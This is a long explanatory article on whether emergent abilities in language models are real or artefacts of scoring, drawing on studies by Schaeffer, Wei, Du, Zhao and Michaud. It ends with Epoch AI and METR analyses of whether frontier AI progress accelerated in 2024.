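The other models with reported emergent abilities were mostly private, so Schaeffer and colleagues turned to published results from BIG-bench. They reasoned that if emergence were a property of the models, it should appear under any reasonable metric. Using the emergence score described earlier, they found possible emergence under at most 5 of the collection's 39 preferred metrics. They also checked a list of emergent abilities labelled by hand by Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper on the subject. In that list, emergence appeared under four metrics, and two of them, exact string match and multiple choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Multiple choice grade awards a point only if the model gives its highest probability to the correct option.

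Berti and colleagues consider the emergence score cut-off of 100 too strict, since even the jump from 20% to 90% in the earlier four-model example scores only 8.5. They suggest that scores between 20 and 100 might also count. The objection is fair, but it doesn't affect the hand-labelled list, which shows a similar concentration.

A bigger problem is the missing base rate. If most BIG-bench tasks use exact match or multiple choice grade, most emergent abilities will appear under those two scores even if scoring has no effect. Schaeffer and colleagues partly address this by noting that BIG-bench often applies several metrics to the same task. A more direct comparison would count how often a task's jump remains under a different score.

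They made that comparison for LaMDA, whose outputs were available. On tasks where LaMDA seemed to improve suddenly under multiple choice grade, the jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score instead. This score adds up the squared differences between the probability the model gives each option and the correct value, which is one for the right option and zero for the others. But Berti and colleagues count only three tasks in this comparison, and say that one of them, on Swahili proverbs, did not look emergent under the original score either.

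Schaeffer and colleagues also raise the possibility that a few results could look emergent by chance because there are so many combinations of task, metric and model family. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, and they estimate about 40 metrics per task and 10 model families. That makes nearly 90,000 combinations, although they put the total at about a million. Searching for a breakpoint at many positions carries the same risk, but here the search is over tasks and scores.

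### Making vision models look emergent

Their third test was to create emergence deliberately. They chose image models because they knew of no reports of abrupt changes in ability there.

One experiment used autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then try to reconstruct it. As the networks grew, their average reconstruction error fell smoothly. The researchers then invented a score that counted an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a cut-off. For some cut-offs, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly.

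Two other experiments changed how many answers had to be right at once. Transformers, the type of network used in language models, improved steadily at classifying handwritten characters from the Omniglot collection. When the researchers gave credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly, the same networks seemed to improve abruptly. An older type of image network also seemed to improve abruptly on handwritten digits under similar scoring, especially when the researchers plotted only a few model sizes.

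These experiments show that a score can create a kink that is absent from a smoother measure of the same outputs. They cannot establish how many published cases arose this way, because the researchers designed the scores to produce the effect.

### Could scoring explain most cases, or all of them?

The paper's limitations section says that language models may still have emergent abilities, and that only some of the previously reported ones appear to be mirages. Schaeffer made a stronger claim in an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI): "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric."

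For most published cases, nobody has the evidence to tell whether the jump would disappear under different scoring. Wei and colleagues had already warned in 2022 that exact-match scoring could make small, compounding improvements look like emergence. They examined six emergent BIG-bench tasks using LaMDA models. On all six, the loss improved even among the smaller models, with up to 27 billion parameters, so these models were making progress although their ordinary scores were close to chance.

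But on the three tasks that required a written answer, the loss also began to improve faster at the scale where the score started to rise sharply. This "elbow" suggests that the scoring exaggerated a change that was partly present in the loss. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a later post on a personal blog, Wei describes the loss as only slightly smoother than the score for a modified arithmetic task. Wei also reports that the loss still had a large kink for a task on transcribing words into phonetic symbols.

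Wei and colleagues also tried the partial-credit metrics that BIG-bench provided for three written-answer tasks, and the jumps remained. That result is less persuasive than it seems, because one of those metrics, BLEU, can give a score of zero to an answer that is partly right. BLEU measures how many of the runs of one, two, three and four words in the model's answer also appear in a reference answer, then takes the geometric mean of the four results, so the score is zero if no run of four words matches. In simulations, Schaeffer and colleagues found that BLEU and another partial-credit metric, ROUGE-L-Sum, could fall sharply after a small increase in the per-token error rate. This objection does not apply to the elbows in the loss.

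GPT-3's three-digit addition scores provide a rough check on the formula. If the formula is right, the negative logarithm of accuracy equals *L* times the per-token loss, so it should follow a power law in parameter count with a single exponent. This value falls from 6.5 to 4.7 between 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters, which implies an exponent of about 0.08. From 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters it falls to 0.22, for an exponent of about 0.94. No single power law can produce both exponents, whatever the length of the answer.

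The mismatch may come partly from the formula's simplifications. The formula ignores guessing and assumes the model samples tokens according to their probabilities, but a test may take the most likely token each time. The mismatch is also compatible with the smooth rise in per-digit accuracy that CSET described, because a smooth curve need not be a power law. Still, steady power-law progress combined with exact-match scoring does not reproduce the most famous example.

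A recent attempt to show the effect in newer models has a similar problem. Alpay and Alakkad gave 23 problems to nine models from six laboratories. Six of the problems needed a two-part answer about when a curve would cross a threshold. Eight models got none of these fully right, and the ninth, Qwen3 14B, got all six. Alpay and Alakkad attribute the jump to scoring, arguing that partial credit rose gradually. But the partial-credit totals they list below the jump are 0, 0.5 and 1.0 out of six, so partial credit also jumps, from 1.0 to 6.0. The models also differ in more than scale, since Qwen3 14B beat some larger ones, such as Gemma 3 27B. They show mathematically that a threshold can turn gradual change into a jump, but this small experiment doesn't show that it did so here, and they say it isn't evidence for their theorems.

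The strongest claim, that no sharp change is real, has the least support. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. Lourie and colleagues (2026) say that careful choices can reduce irregular scaling without eliminating it. The evidence against the claim includes a 2024 study by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, in which jumps persisted under two continuous scores.

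Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a smooth score. If the probability of the correct token grows from one in a million to one in a thousand and then to one in two, the loss improves steadily but the probability seems to jump at the end, even though both scores are continuous. A single check is therefore not enough. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises researchers to try a continuous score, analyse easy and hard questions separately, vary the prompts, remove the solved examples, and look for internal measurements that change before the visible jump.

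### What if only the exact answer matters?

Wei's main reply is that exact match is often the right score. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. Although 37 is closer than −2.591, giving it partial credit does little to test whether the model can add, and any rule for how much credit to give would be arbitrary.

This is a stronger argument for the importance of emergence than for a sharp change inside the model. A company deciding whether to rely on a model's arithmetic needs to know how often the whole answer is right, and finding another score that improves smoothly does not change that rate. But the jump's disappearance under a smoother score is relevant to whether a larger model works in a new way.

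Wei also answers two objections about how researchers plot the curves. One is that a logarithmic horizontal axis creates the jump. Wei replotted the arithmetic results on a linear axis and still saw a spike between about 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The other is that the curve would be smooth if there were enough models along it, because adding one parameter to a model with a million would hardly change it. Wei accepts that this may be true, but replies that researchers still couldn't predict the rise from the smaller models' flat scores, and that some abilities are unpredictable even from a model trained with half as much computation.

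The scoring argument is hardest to apply to tasks where performance gets worse before it gets better. Wei points to tasks where scores fell over several model sizes and then rose suddenly, and doubts that a different metric would make them smooth. The formula supports this doubt, because if *p* keeps increasing, so does *p* raised to any positive power, and exact match alone therefore cannot turn steady improvement into a dip. But multiple-choice accuracy can fall even as the model gives the right option more probability, if a wrong option gains faster.

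The computer scientist Boaz Barak takes a position between the two sides. In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory, he compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Measuring the height explains the sharp rise, but the hurdle still matters because many real tasks, especially those that involve a long chain of reasoning, need every step to succeed.

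Barak adds that people often don't know how to divide a difficult task into simpler, predictable steps until someone has solved it. A mathematical proof or a plan for breaking into a computer network has no obvious units to count, unlike addition, which has digits. Researchers might therefore predict a larger model's loss accurately without knowing which new tasks it will be able to do. The ReFORM Reading Group slides also suggest that many abilities people care about may not depend smoothly on per-token probabilities.

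### Why a smooth score may not forecast the exact one

Wei agrees that a smooth substitute metric would be very valuable if it could predict the exact score, but he wrote in that 2023 post that he had seen no substantial evidence of one. Even in arithmetic, where the substitute is obvious, converting it to the exact score depends on how the errors are distributed.

The sixth model in the table gets 75% of tokens right. If its errors are independent, 5.6% of its ten-token answers are perfect. If all the errors fall in a quarter of the answers, 75% are perfect. If every answer contains at least one error, none are perfect. Per-token accuracy is the same in all three cases, so even a perfect forecast of it would leave the exact-match rate, the score that users care about, anywhere from 0% to 75%.

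Exact-match scoring also magnifies small errors in forecasts of per-token accuracy. If tokens are independent, a predicted per-token accuracy of 93% gives an exact-match rate of 48% on a 10-token answer. If the true accuracy were 91% or 95%, the rate would be 39% or 60%. On a 50-token answer, the same two-point errors would put the rate between about 1% and 8%.

Multiple-choice tests have a different problem, because accuracy depends partly on how a model spreads probability over the wrong options. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied this in five model families on twelve benchmarks in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They give the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.4 to the correct option out of four. If it divides the other 0.6 equally, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly.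 If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. To predict the model's accuracy, a forecaster therefore also has to know how the probabilities of the wrong options will change.

The researchers measured how closely the results for individual questions tracked training computation at each step in calculating a score. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, they began with the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer. Its correlation with computation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. They then divided that probability by the total for all the listed options, which brings the wrong options into the calculation. After this step, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75. Converting the result into right-or-wrong accuracy reduced the correlations further.

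The Brier score did not solve this problem. It is continuous and had removed LaMDA's jumps in the 2023 paper, but it also depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong options. In the example above, it would be 0.48 if the model spread the remaining probability evenly and 0.72 if it put all of it on one wrong option. Switching to the Brier score barely changed the correlations, so removing a jump from a curve did not make the underlying results easier to predict.

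These fluctuations also don't cancel out over a large test. When a model shifts probability from one wrong option to another, its accuracy changes only if one of them was close to overtaking the correct answer, and you can't tell how often that happens from an average over many questions. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to every wrong option on every question. They were somewhat encouraged that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tend to rise together. But for a given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude, and they left open whether anyone could extrapolate such trends accurately.

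## Are there sharp changes that a smoother score does not remove?

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found two exams on which a continuous score did not smooth out the sudden jump, which implies that all-or-nothing scoring is not the only cause of such jumps.

They trained three models from scratch, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on 12 benchmarks, then plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of model size or computation. The three models' points fell on the same curve, so a small model performed about as well as a large one with the same loss.

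On eight of the benchmarks, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, the GSM8K mathematics problems and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On all four, every model scored at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The researchers also trained 28 smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens each, which stayed close to chance on the same four tests.

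For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with two continuous scores. One was the average probability the model gave to the correct option, which is 25% if the model guesses. The other was the Brier score, the sum of the squared errors in the probabilities for all the options, so lower is better.

The probability of the correct option stayed flat and then rose at the same loss threshold as accuracy. The Brier score was already improving before that, but it can improve without the model learning anything about the questions. On these tests, a model that always picks option A with complete confidence scores 1.5, and one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Du and colleagues therefore count only scores below 0.75 as progress, and the models did not get below 0.75 until they reached the loss threshold.

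Du and colleagues make the same objection to the LaMDA results in which Schaeffer and colleagues had removed jumps by switching to the Brier score. They suspect that Schaeffer's team divided each score by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model did better than spreading its probability evenly, and the smooth part of the curves would show models becoming less overconfident without getting better at choosing answers.

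### What the loss threshold leaves open

The change at 2.2 is a kink, since scores climb gradually after it. Du and colleagues located it by looking at the plots, without fitting a breakpoint or comparing it with a smoothly accelerating curve. They also scored the two mathematics tests only by exact match, so just two of the four cases have evidence from continuous scores.

Nobody has explained why four tests in two languages and two answer formats should share a threshold. Du and colleagues suggest that these tests are harder than the other eight, but that wouldn't make them all start improving at the same loss. The threshold value can't be applied to other developers' models, because loss depends on the training text and the tokenizer. Published models couldn't be used to check the threshold either, because the largest model in the open Pythia family does not beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K,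 and Meta had not released the intermediate checkpoints of its LLaMA models.

Training data probably affects the threshold too. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that training on multiple-choice questions made MMLU scores start rising at much smaller scales. Two models with the same overall loss could therefore differ on MMLU if one had trained on more of these questions.

A threshold in loss implies one in model size, but small errors in the first become large errors in the second. If η is the loss threshold and *L*∞ is the floor in the scaling law, Du and colleagues calculate that, with a fixed amount of data, the ability appears when the number of parameters *N* satisfies

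$$N \ge N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

where *N*₀ and α are constants from the scaling law. Suppose the floor is 1.7 and α is 0.3. Moving the threshold from 2.20 to 2.15 then raises the required size by 42%.

### When luck decides which runs succeed

All of these curves follow a single training run at each model size, which can be misleading. In an ICML 2026 paper, Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seeds. The results often fell into two clusters, one of failures and one of successes, and larger models were more likely to be in the successful cluster.

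To see how this affects a scaling curve, suppose that every failed run scores 2%, every successful run scores 90%, and the chance of success rises steadily across six model sizes.

| Model size | Successful runs | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6% | 2% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| 3 | 40% | 37% | 2% |
| 4 | 60% | 55% | 90% |
| 5 | 80% | 72% | 90% |
| 6 | 95% | 86% | 90% |

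The average rises smoothly, but the median jumps by 88 points when the share of successes passes one half. A researcher who trains one model of each size will see only scores of 2% and 90%. The curve has a 55% chance of showing a single clean jump, which could fall between any two neighbouring sizes. Almost all the other possible curves go down at least once. Using the same seed at every size wouldn't help, because models of different sizes have different sets of weights, so a shared seed doesn't make their starting points comparable.

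Someone who ran a breakpoint test on one of these curves would probably find a large break and attribute it to scale. Even the average takes many runs to measure. At the third size, its standard error is about 14 points with ten seeds and 3 with 200.

For their main experiment, on addition, Zhao and colleagues trained models with 200 seeds at each size. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers, with answers written backwards and position hints added to make the task easier. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average score and the share of runs scoring above 20% rose more gradually.

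One change in these experiments was abrupt even across hundreds of seeds. No run could handle the longer numbers until the models reached three layers or a width of two attention heads (the components that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones). At that size, some runs succeeded and formed a separate cluster. Most still failed, so a researcher with one run per size would usually have placed the threshold too high.

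The clusters could still have come from exact-match scoring, so the researchers replaced it with a continuous measure. For each sum, they took the loss on the token that the model predicted worst, then averaged these losses over all the sums. The runs still fell into clusters. This measure is strict, because one badly predicted digit sets the score for the whole answer, but it has no cut-off that could turn a small improvement into a jump.

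Their counting task, with 250 seeds per size, suggests why some scores get worse before they get better. As the researchers widened the networks, average accuracy fell and then recovered. Among the runs that scored at least 50%, accuracy kept improving, but the share of runs that reached 50% dipped. Wei had doubted that a different metric could smooth out such dips in published results. Separating successful runs from failed ones is a possible alternative to changing the metric, at least when there are enough runs.

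### Clusters in language tasks

Training hundreds of large language models was too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with existing models. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the weights in the final attention layer and the output layer with random ones, and resumed training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. For each mixture, they trained 80 such copies of the smaller model.

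When 5% of the training data came from MMLU, most copies scored near zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because they didn't produce valid answers. At 10%, the copies split into a group scoring near zero and a group scoring 25% or above. Above 20%, all the copies scored around chance or better. The larger model consistently reached that level with 10% MMLU data.

The split at 10% also appeared in the loss on MMLU answers. A dip test, which measures how far a set of results is from having a single peak, gave a p-value below 0.001. The training loss had only one peak, so it would not have shown which copies had failed. But the two groups differed mainly in whether they had relearned the answer format, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether models learn law or medicine suddenly.

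In a third experiment, small models learned to turn statements into questions. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a model that follows a rule based on the sentence's structure produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that follows the rule of moving the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The questions in the training data fitted both rules. Of 80 six-layer models trained on the same mixture, most learned the first rule and scored 100% on new sentences, but some learned the second and scored zero. Three-layer models clustered around 70%, because they followed neither rule consistently.

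Average accuracy did not always change smoothly in this task. It jumped from near zero to about 80% when the researchers raised the proportion of training sentences that favoured the correct rule to 10%. The chance of success itself changed abruptly in this case, so the jump was not just a gradual trend obscured by variation between seeds.

Results on ordinary benchmarks look much more stable across random seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and finds generally consistent accuracy among models of the same size. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss. On the hardest tests, though, every model scored at chance, so there was no success that could vary between seeds.

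The individual answers were less consistent. Van der Wal's team measured agreement between seeds on a scale where zero is the agreement expected by chance and one means identical answers, and agreement settled at only about 0.5. Two models can therefore have the same overall accuracy while getting different questions right. If each question depends on a slightly different skill, luck can determine many of the skills a model learns, and its effects can still largely cancel out in the average accuracy.

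### Finding the right place to look

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Vatsal Baherwani and colleagues use the same 50 Pythia runs to investigate what changes inside a model when an ability appears. They track the probability of the correct next token on four simple tasks. In one, the prompt gives a string of numbers and then repeats it without the last number, which the model has to supply. The other tasks are completing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list, and identifying which of two people is receiving something.

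On the number-copying task, all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million succeeded by the end of training, but some smaller models never did. Larger models learned earlier on average, though the timing varied between models of the same size trained with different seeds. Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints.

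To find the cause, the researchers compared the first successful checkpoint with the one before it. They ran the prompt through the later model and recorded its attention patterns, which show how strongly each head draws on each earlier token. They then ran the same prompt through the earlier model, replacing one head's pattern with the later version without changing any weights. After repeating this for every head, they replaced the 16 most influential patterns together, and the earlier model gained most of the missing ability.

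This is stronger evidence than timing alone, because the researchers altered the attention patterns and the output changed. The earlier model could already do much of the remaining computation and mainly lacked the right attention patterns. In the copying task, for example, one important head had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the number that needed copying.

They also trained small models on artificial tasks for which they knew the correct attention pattern. In one task, each cell in a row depended on a few neighbouring cells in the row before. With 512 cells per row, the models made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers nudged the attention towards the correct cells, the models learned almost immediately and the abrupt drop in loss disappeared. Longer rows normally caused longer plateaus, but with the nudge the plateau lasted only about 100 steps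 at any length. The slow search for the correct attention pattern seems to cause both the plateau and the sudden improvement after it.

An earlier experiment by Olsson's team, which Barez and colleagues describe, supports the same conclusion. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, normally need two layers. The team modified the architecture so that the same mechanism could form in one layer. One-layer models then gained an ability to learn from their context that they otherwise never developed, and in deeper models the change came earlier.

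The Pythia results have several weaknesses as evidence of sharp emergence:

- Each main experiment uses a single prompt. Different prompts for the same task succeeded at different times, so an average over many prompts would rise less steeply.
- The researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the prompt they were testing. When they compared pairs of copying prompts in the largest models, an average of 6 of the 16 heads were the same. Chance would give about 1.5, so there is a shared mechanism, but much of each set is specific to the prompt.
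- After the first 1,000 steps, the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and the model processes about 2 billion tokens between them. An improvement spread evenly over that interval would look like a jump.
- Correct-token probability is continuous, but it can still make a steady improvement in the loss look like a jump.

Ability can also rise sharply without any single component changing sharply. Barez and colleagues report controlled experiments in which many attention heads gradually came to act like induction heads, and their combined effect produced a sudden transition. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes models that slowly learned useful internal features while their performance stayed poor, then suddenly mastered the whole task.

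### How small jumps add up to a smooth loss

If models learn skills abruptly, it may seem odd that their overall loss falls so smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed an explanation. They suppose that predicting text requires a huge number of separate skills, which they call quanta, and that a model either has a given skill or lacks it. It learns the most frequently used skills first. The share of tokens that need the *k*th skill follows a power law:

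$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

Assume that each token depends on one skill, and that learning the skill lowers the loss on those tokens from *b* to *a*. After the model has learned *n* skills, the average loss is *a* plus the extra loss on every token whose skill is still missing:

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\approx\; a + \text{constant}\times n^{-\alpha}$$

The sum over the missing skills is close to a power law, which gives the smooth curve. With α = 1, the first skill removes 61% of the avoidable loss, the tenth removes 0.6% and the hundredth removes 0.006%. The hundredth skill is just as sudden as the first on the tokens that need it, but its effect is too small to notice in the average.

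If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills is proportional to model size *N*, and the avoidable loss falls as *N*^(−α). If data is the limit instead, and a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, it learns rare skills only from a larger dataset. The avoidable loss then falls more slowly, with an exponent of α/(α + 1).

Michaud and colleagues built a task with this structure from 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones was odd or even. Some subtasks appeared much more often than others. Small networks learned individual subtasks suddenly, roughly from most to least frequent, while the average loss followed a power law. The experiment shows that average loss can fall smoothly even when individual abilities appear suddenly, but the researchers designed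 the data to make that possible.

The results are less clear for real text. Michaud's team examined the losses of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular model size, but for most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that these tokens depend on several skills at once. They also acknowledge that learning may not be made of discrete pieces, and that a smooth process could be a simpler explanation. With only one run per size, some of the apparent drops could be noise.

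They tried to find the skills directly by grouping tokens on which a small model's weights needed similar adjustments. Some groups matched a recognizable skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with the −1.08 that the theory predicted from the loss curve. The measurement was uncertain by at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but is a weak test of it.

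*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also reports that the theory accurately predicts how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with training steps. The paper proposes a "domino" model, in which learning one skill allows learning of the next to begin. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them, which would also mean that frequency doesn't fully predict the order of learning.

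The quantization model predicts that a benchmark score will rise sharply if the benchmark depends on one skill, or on several that a language model learns at nearly the same scale. It predicts a gradual rise if the skills are learned at widely different scales. The overall loss can be smooth in either case.

### Recovering the hidden changes

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA, a method for looking for sudden changes without deciding beforehand which skill to test. POLCA separates the loss by token. A token that needs several skills may still have a smooth loss curve, so POLCA also divides each token's loss according to how the model's weights moved.

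It begins by choosing a set of directions, each a particular combination of changes to the weights. At successive checkpoints, the researchers select directions in which the loss surface curves most steeply. They then estimate how much movement in each direction contributed to the change in a token's loss. Leaving out a correction for curvature, the contribution of direction *b* for token *x* is

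$$\langle b,\nabla L(x)\rangle \;\times\; \langle b,\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

The first factor is how quickly the loss on *x* changes when the weights move along *b*. The second is how far the weights, θ, moved along *b* between two checkpoints. Adding up these contributions over training gives a curve for each token and direction. A clustering program then groups tokens whose curves have similar shapes, and the researchers check what the tokens in each group have in common.

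They first tried this on three-digit addition, the same kind of problem that produced GPT-3's famous curve. They trained a model with 9 million parameters and followed its loss on 5,000 output tokens. Clustering the ordinary loss curves mostly separated the digits by position and did not isolate the tokens that required carrying a 1. Those tokens made up only 51% of its best cluster, compared with 97% for POLCA and 79% for an older method that divided the loss among individual weights.

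The ordinary loss levelled off after about 1,000 training steps. In 36% of the POLCA clusters, the sharpest change came after that point, compared with 2% for the older method and none for the ordinary loss curves. So the model was still learning to carry, or something closely related, while its loss curve showed no sharp change.

The second test used a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. POLCA found clusters for several grammatical patterns, including the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The researchers kept 26 directions along which the average loss had fallen, and 22 of these had at least one cluster that fit a simple grammatical label. They chose the final labels partly by hand, so some may describe patterns that the model doesn't rely on.

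Movement in other directions may offset a sudden change along one direction, so what the model can do may not change suddenly. Some of the Wikipedia clusters moved in opposite ways along the same direction. For each direction, the researchers discarded the tokens whose loss it had increased, about half of all tokens. They dated each breakthrough with the sharpest-angle rule described earlier, which finds a breakthrough even in a gradual curve. The carrying result is the most convincing because they could check the cluster against a skill they already understood.

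### What carries over to frontier models?

Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than today's frontier systems. Du and colleagues studied models with up to 32 billion parameters, but with only one training run per size. The studies that repeated training from scratch used models with at most 410 million parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues mention another team's ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, but the checkpoints from those runs are not public. Training a frontier model hundreds of times to see how often it learns a skill would be extremely expensive.

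In the addition and copying experiments, larger models eventually succeeded much more reliably, so luck in the choice of seed should matter little for skills that are easy at frontier scale. It could matter more for skills at the edge of what the newest models can learn, but no experiment has measured this. Du and colleagues also warn that thresholds at one scale do not guarantee further thresholds at larger scales.

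The results weaken the common reassurance that if a small model lacks some ability after training, models of that size can't acquire it. If 5% of training runs would succeed, ten runs would all fail 60% of the time. A developer would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

A stable benchmark average also gives limited reassurance about any particular ability. The Pythia models had very similar average accuracy, but their individual answers differed much more. Judging whether a model can carry out one specific dangerous task is more like predicting a single answer than predicting the average.

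## Did frontier AI progress speed up at a breakpoint in 2024?

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that, according to a two-line fit by Epoch AI. Epoch AI also found that growth in the length of tasks AI models can complete sped up by 40% starting in October 2024. Later comparisons support a speed-up, at least in programming and mathematics. The dates are much less certain, and the best evidence about the cause comes from sources other than the breakpoint fits.

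### How the two measures work

ECI, which puts many benchmarks on one scale, assumes that a model's score on each one follows an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how quickly the score changes with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. No model has a score on every benchmark, but different models share some benchmarks, so a single fit can estimate all the abilities and difficulties. Setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 fixes the scale.

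METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, measures ability in working time instead. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, each model attempts each task about eight times, and people do the tasks too, to show how long they take. Most of the tasks involve software or research engineering. For each model, METR then fits a curve relating success to the human time *t*:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

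A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR plots horizons on a logarithmic axis, so a straight line means horizons double at regular intervals.

Both groups normally fit their trends only to models that set a new record on release.

### The corner in April 2024

Epoch's fit covered 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 set a record. The researchers tried 5,000 dates for the breakpoint, and 8 April 2024 gave the smallest squared error. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after, a ratio of 1.85. This is close to the 1.95-fold acceleration Ho and colleagues had estimated in the Rosetta Stone paper.

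Adding the corner lowered the BIC from 50.4 to 47.0, which favours a break but falls short of the six-point margin in the illustrative rule given earlier. When Epoch resampled the data 2,000 times, the fit with the corner had the lower BIC in about 80% of the samples. Resampling is a useful check on whether a few AI models drive the result, but it can't show how often a steady trend would produce such a corner, because every sample came from data that already bend. Ho and colleagues' detector found an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

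Epoch's estimates are very uncertain. The 90% interval for the slope ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the breakpoint date runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

The records themselves suggest why. Dividing them into four periods gives these average rates:

| Period | Best score at start and end | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 to March 2022 | 104.0 to 118.6 | 55 |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 118.6 to 125.8 | 7 |
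| March 2023 to April 2024 | 125.8 to 127.3 | 1 |
| April 2024 to November 2025 | 127.3 to 154.0 | 17 |

Before the breakpoint, the record rose in a burst, then at an ordinary pace for a year, and then barely moved for 13 months after GPT-4, so progress was far from a steady 8 points a year. The burst may be partly noise, because the early models have few benchmark scores. The interval for DeepMind's Gopher, the oldest record-holder, runs from 82 to 110. The five oldest records account for more than three quarters of the squared error left after fitting the breakpoint.

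One could therefore describe 2024 equally well as the end of a lull or the start of a new era. Epoch reports that its conclusions hold when models from before 2023 are excluded, but the lull then makes up most of the remaining period before the break.

### New tasks, a faster trend

METR's first estimate of a speed-up in 2024 used only six data points, according to a forum post also called *METR Time Horizons*. Data from more models has since strengthened the case, but a revision in January 2026 showed how much the estimated speed depends on the tasks used.

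METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, which brought the total from 170 to 228, and it corrected 53 others. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests to different software, which had a smaller effect. It then retested 14 models.

| Models included in the trend | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
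| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The horizon grows about 10-fold in a year if it doubles every 109 days, and about 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days. The speed-up since 2024 relative to the long-run trend grew from 1.8-fold to 2.2-fold.

The long-run figure stayed the same partly because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The recent trend steepened because older models did worse on the new tasks and newer ones did better. Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 had changed, but GPT-4's estimated horizon fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes. A line through just those two models implies a doubling every 188 days on the old tasks and every 148 days on the new ones.

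METR considers the new tasks an improvement and thinks they probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The revised doubling time since 2023 is also within the old interval of 129 to 211 days. But the two sets of tasks overlap heavily, so their results should agree more closely than that interval allows. METR had also measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks; the rest are estimates. An error in those estimates would stretch or compress the upper end of the scale, where all the newest models are.

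### Eight curves, tested on later data

Steady acceleration also passes a break test, so a broken line may fit better than a straight one and still be the wrong curve. Epoch AI had not checked for this in its first analysis, but its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, listed here from the slowest implied growth to the fastest.

| Curve | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Straight line | Constant progress |
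| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
| Piecewise line | One corner or none, as BIC prefers |
| Log-augmented line | Very gentle acceleration |
| Quadratic | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | Acceleration at a fitted power of time |
| Exponential | Growth in proportion to the level already reached |
| Hyperbolic | Growth that becomes infinite at a finite date |

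Reasoning models are language models that write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024.

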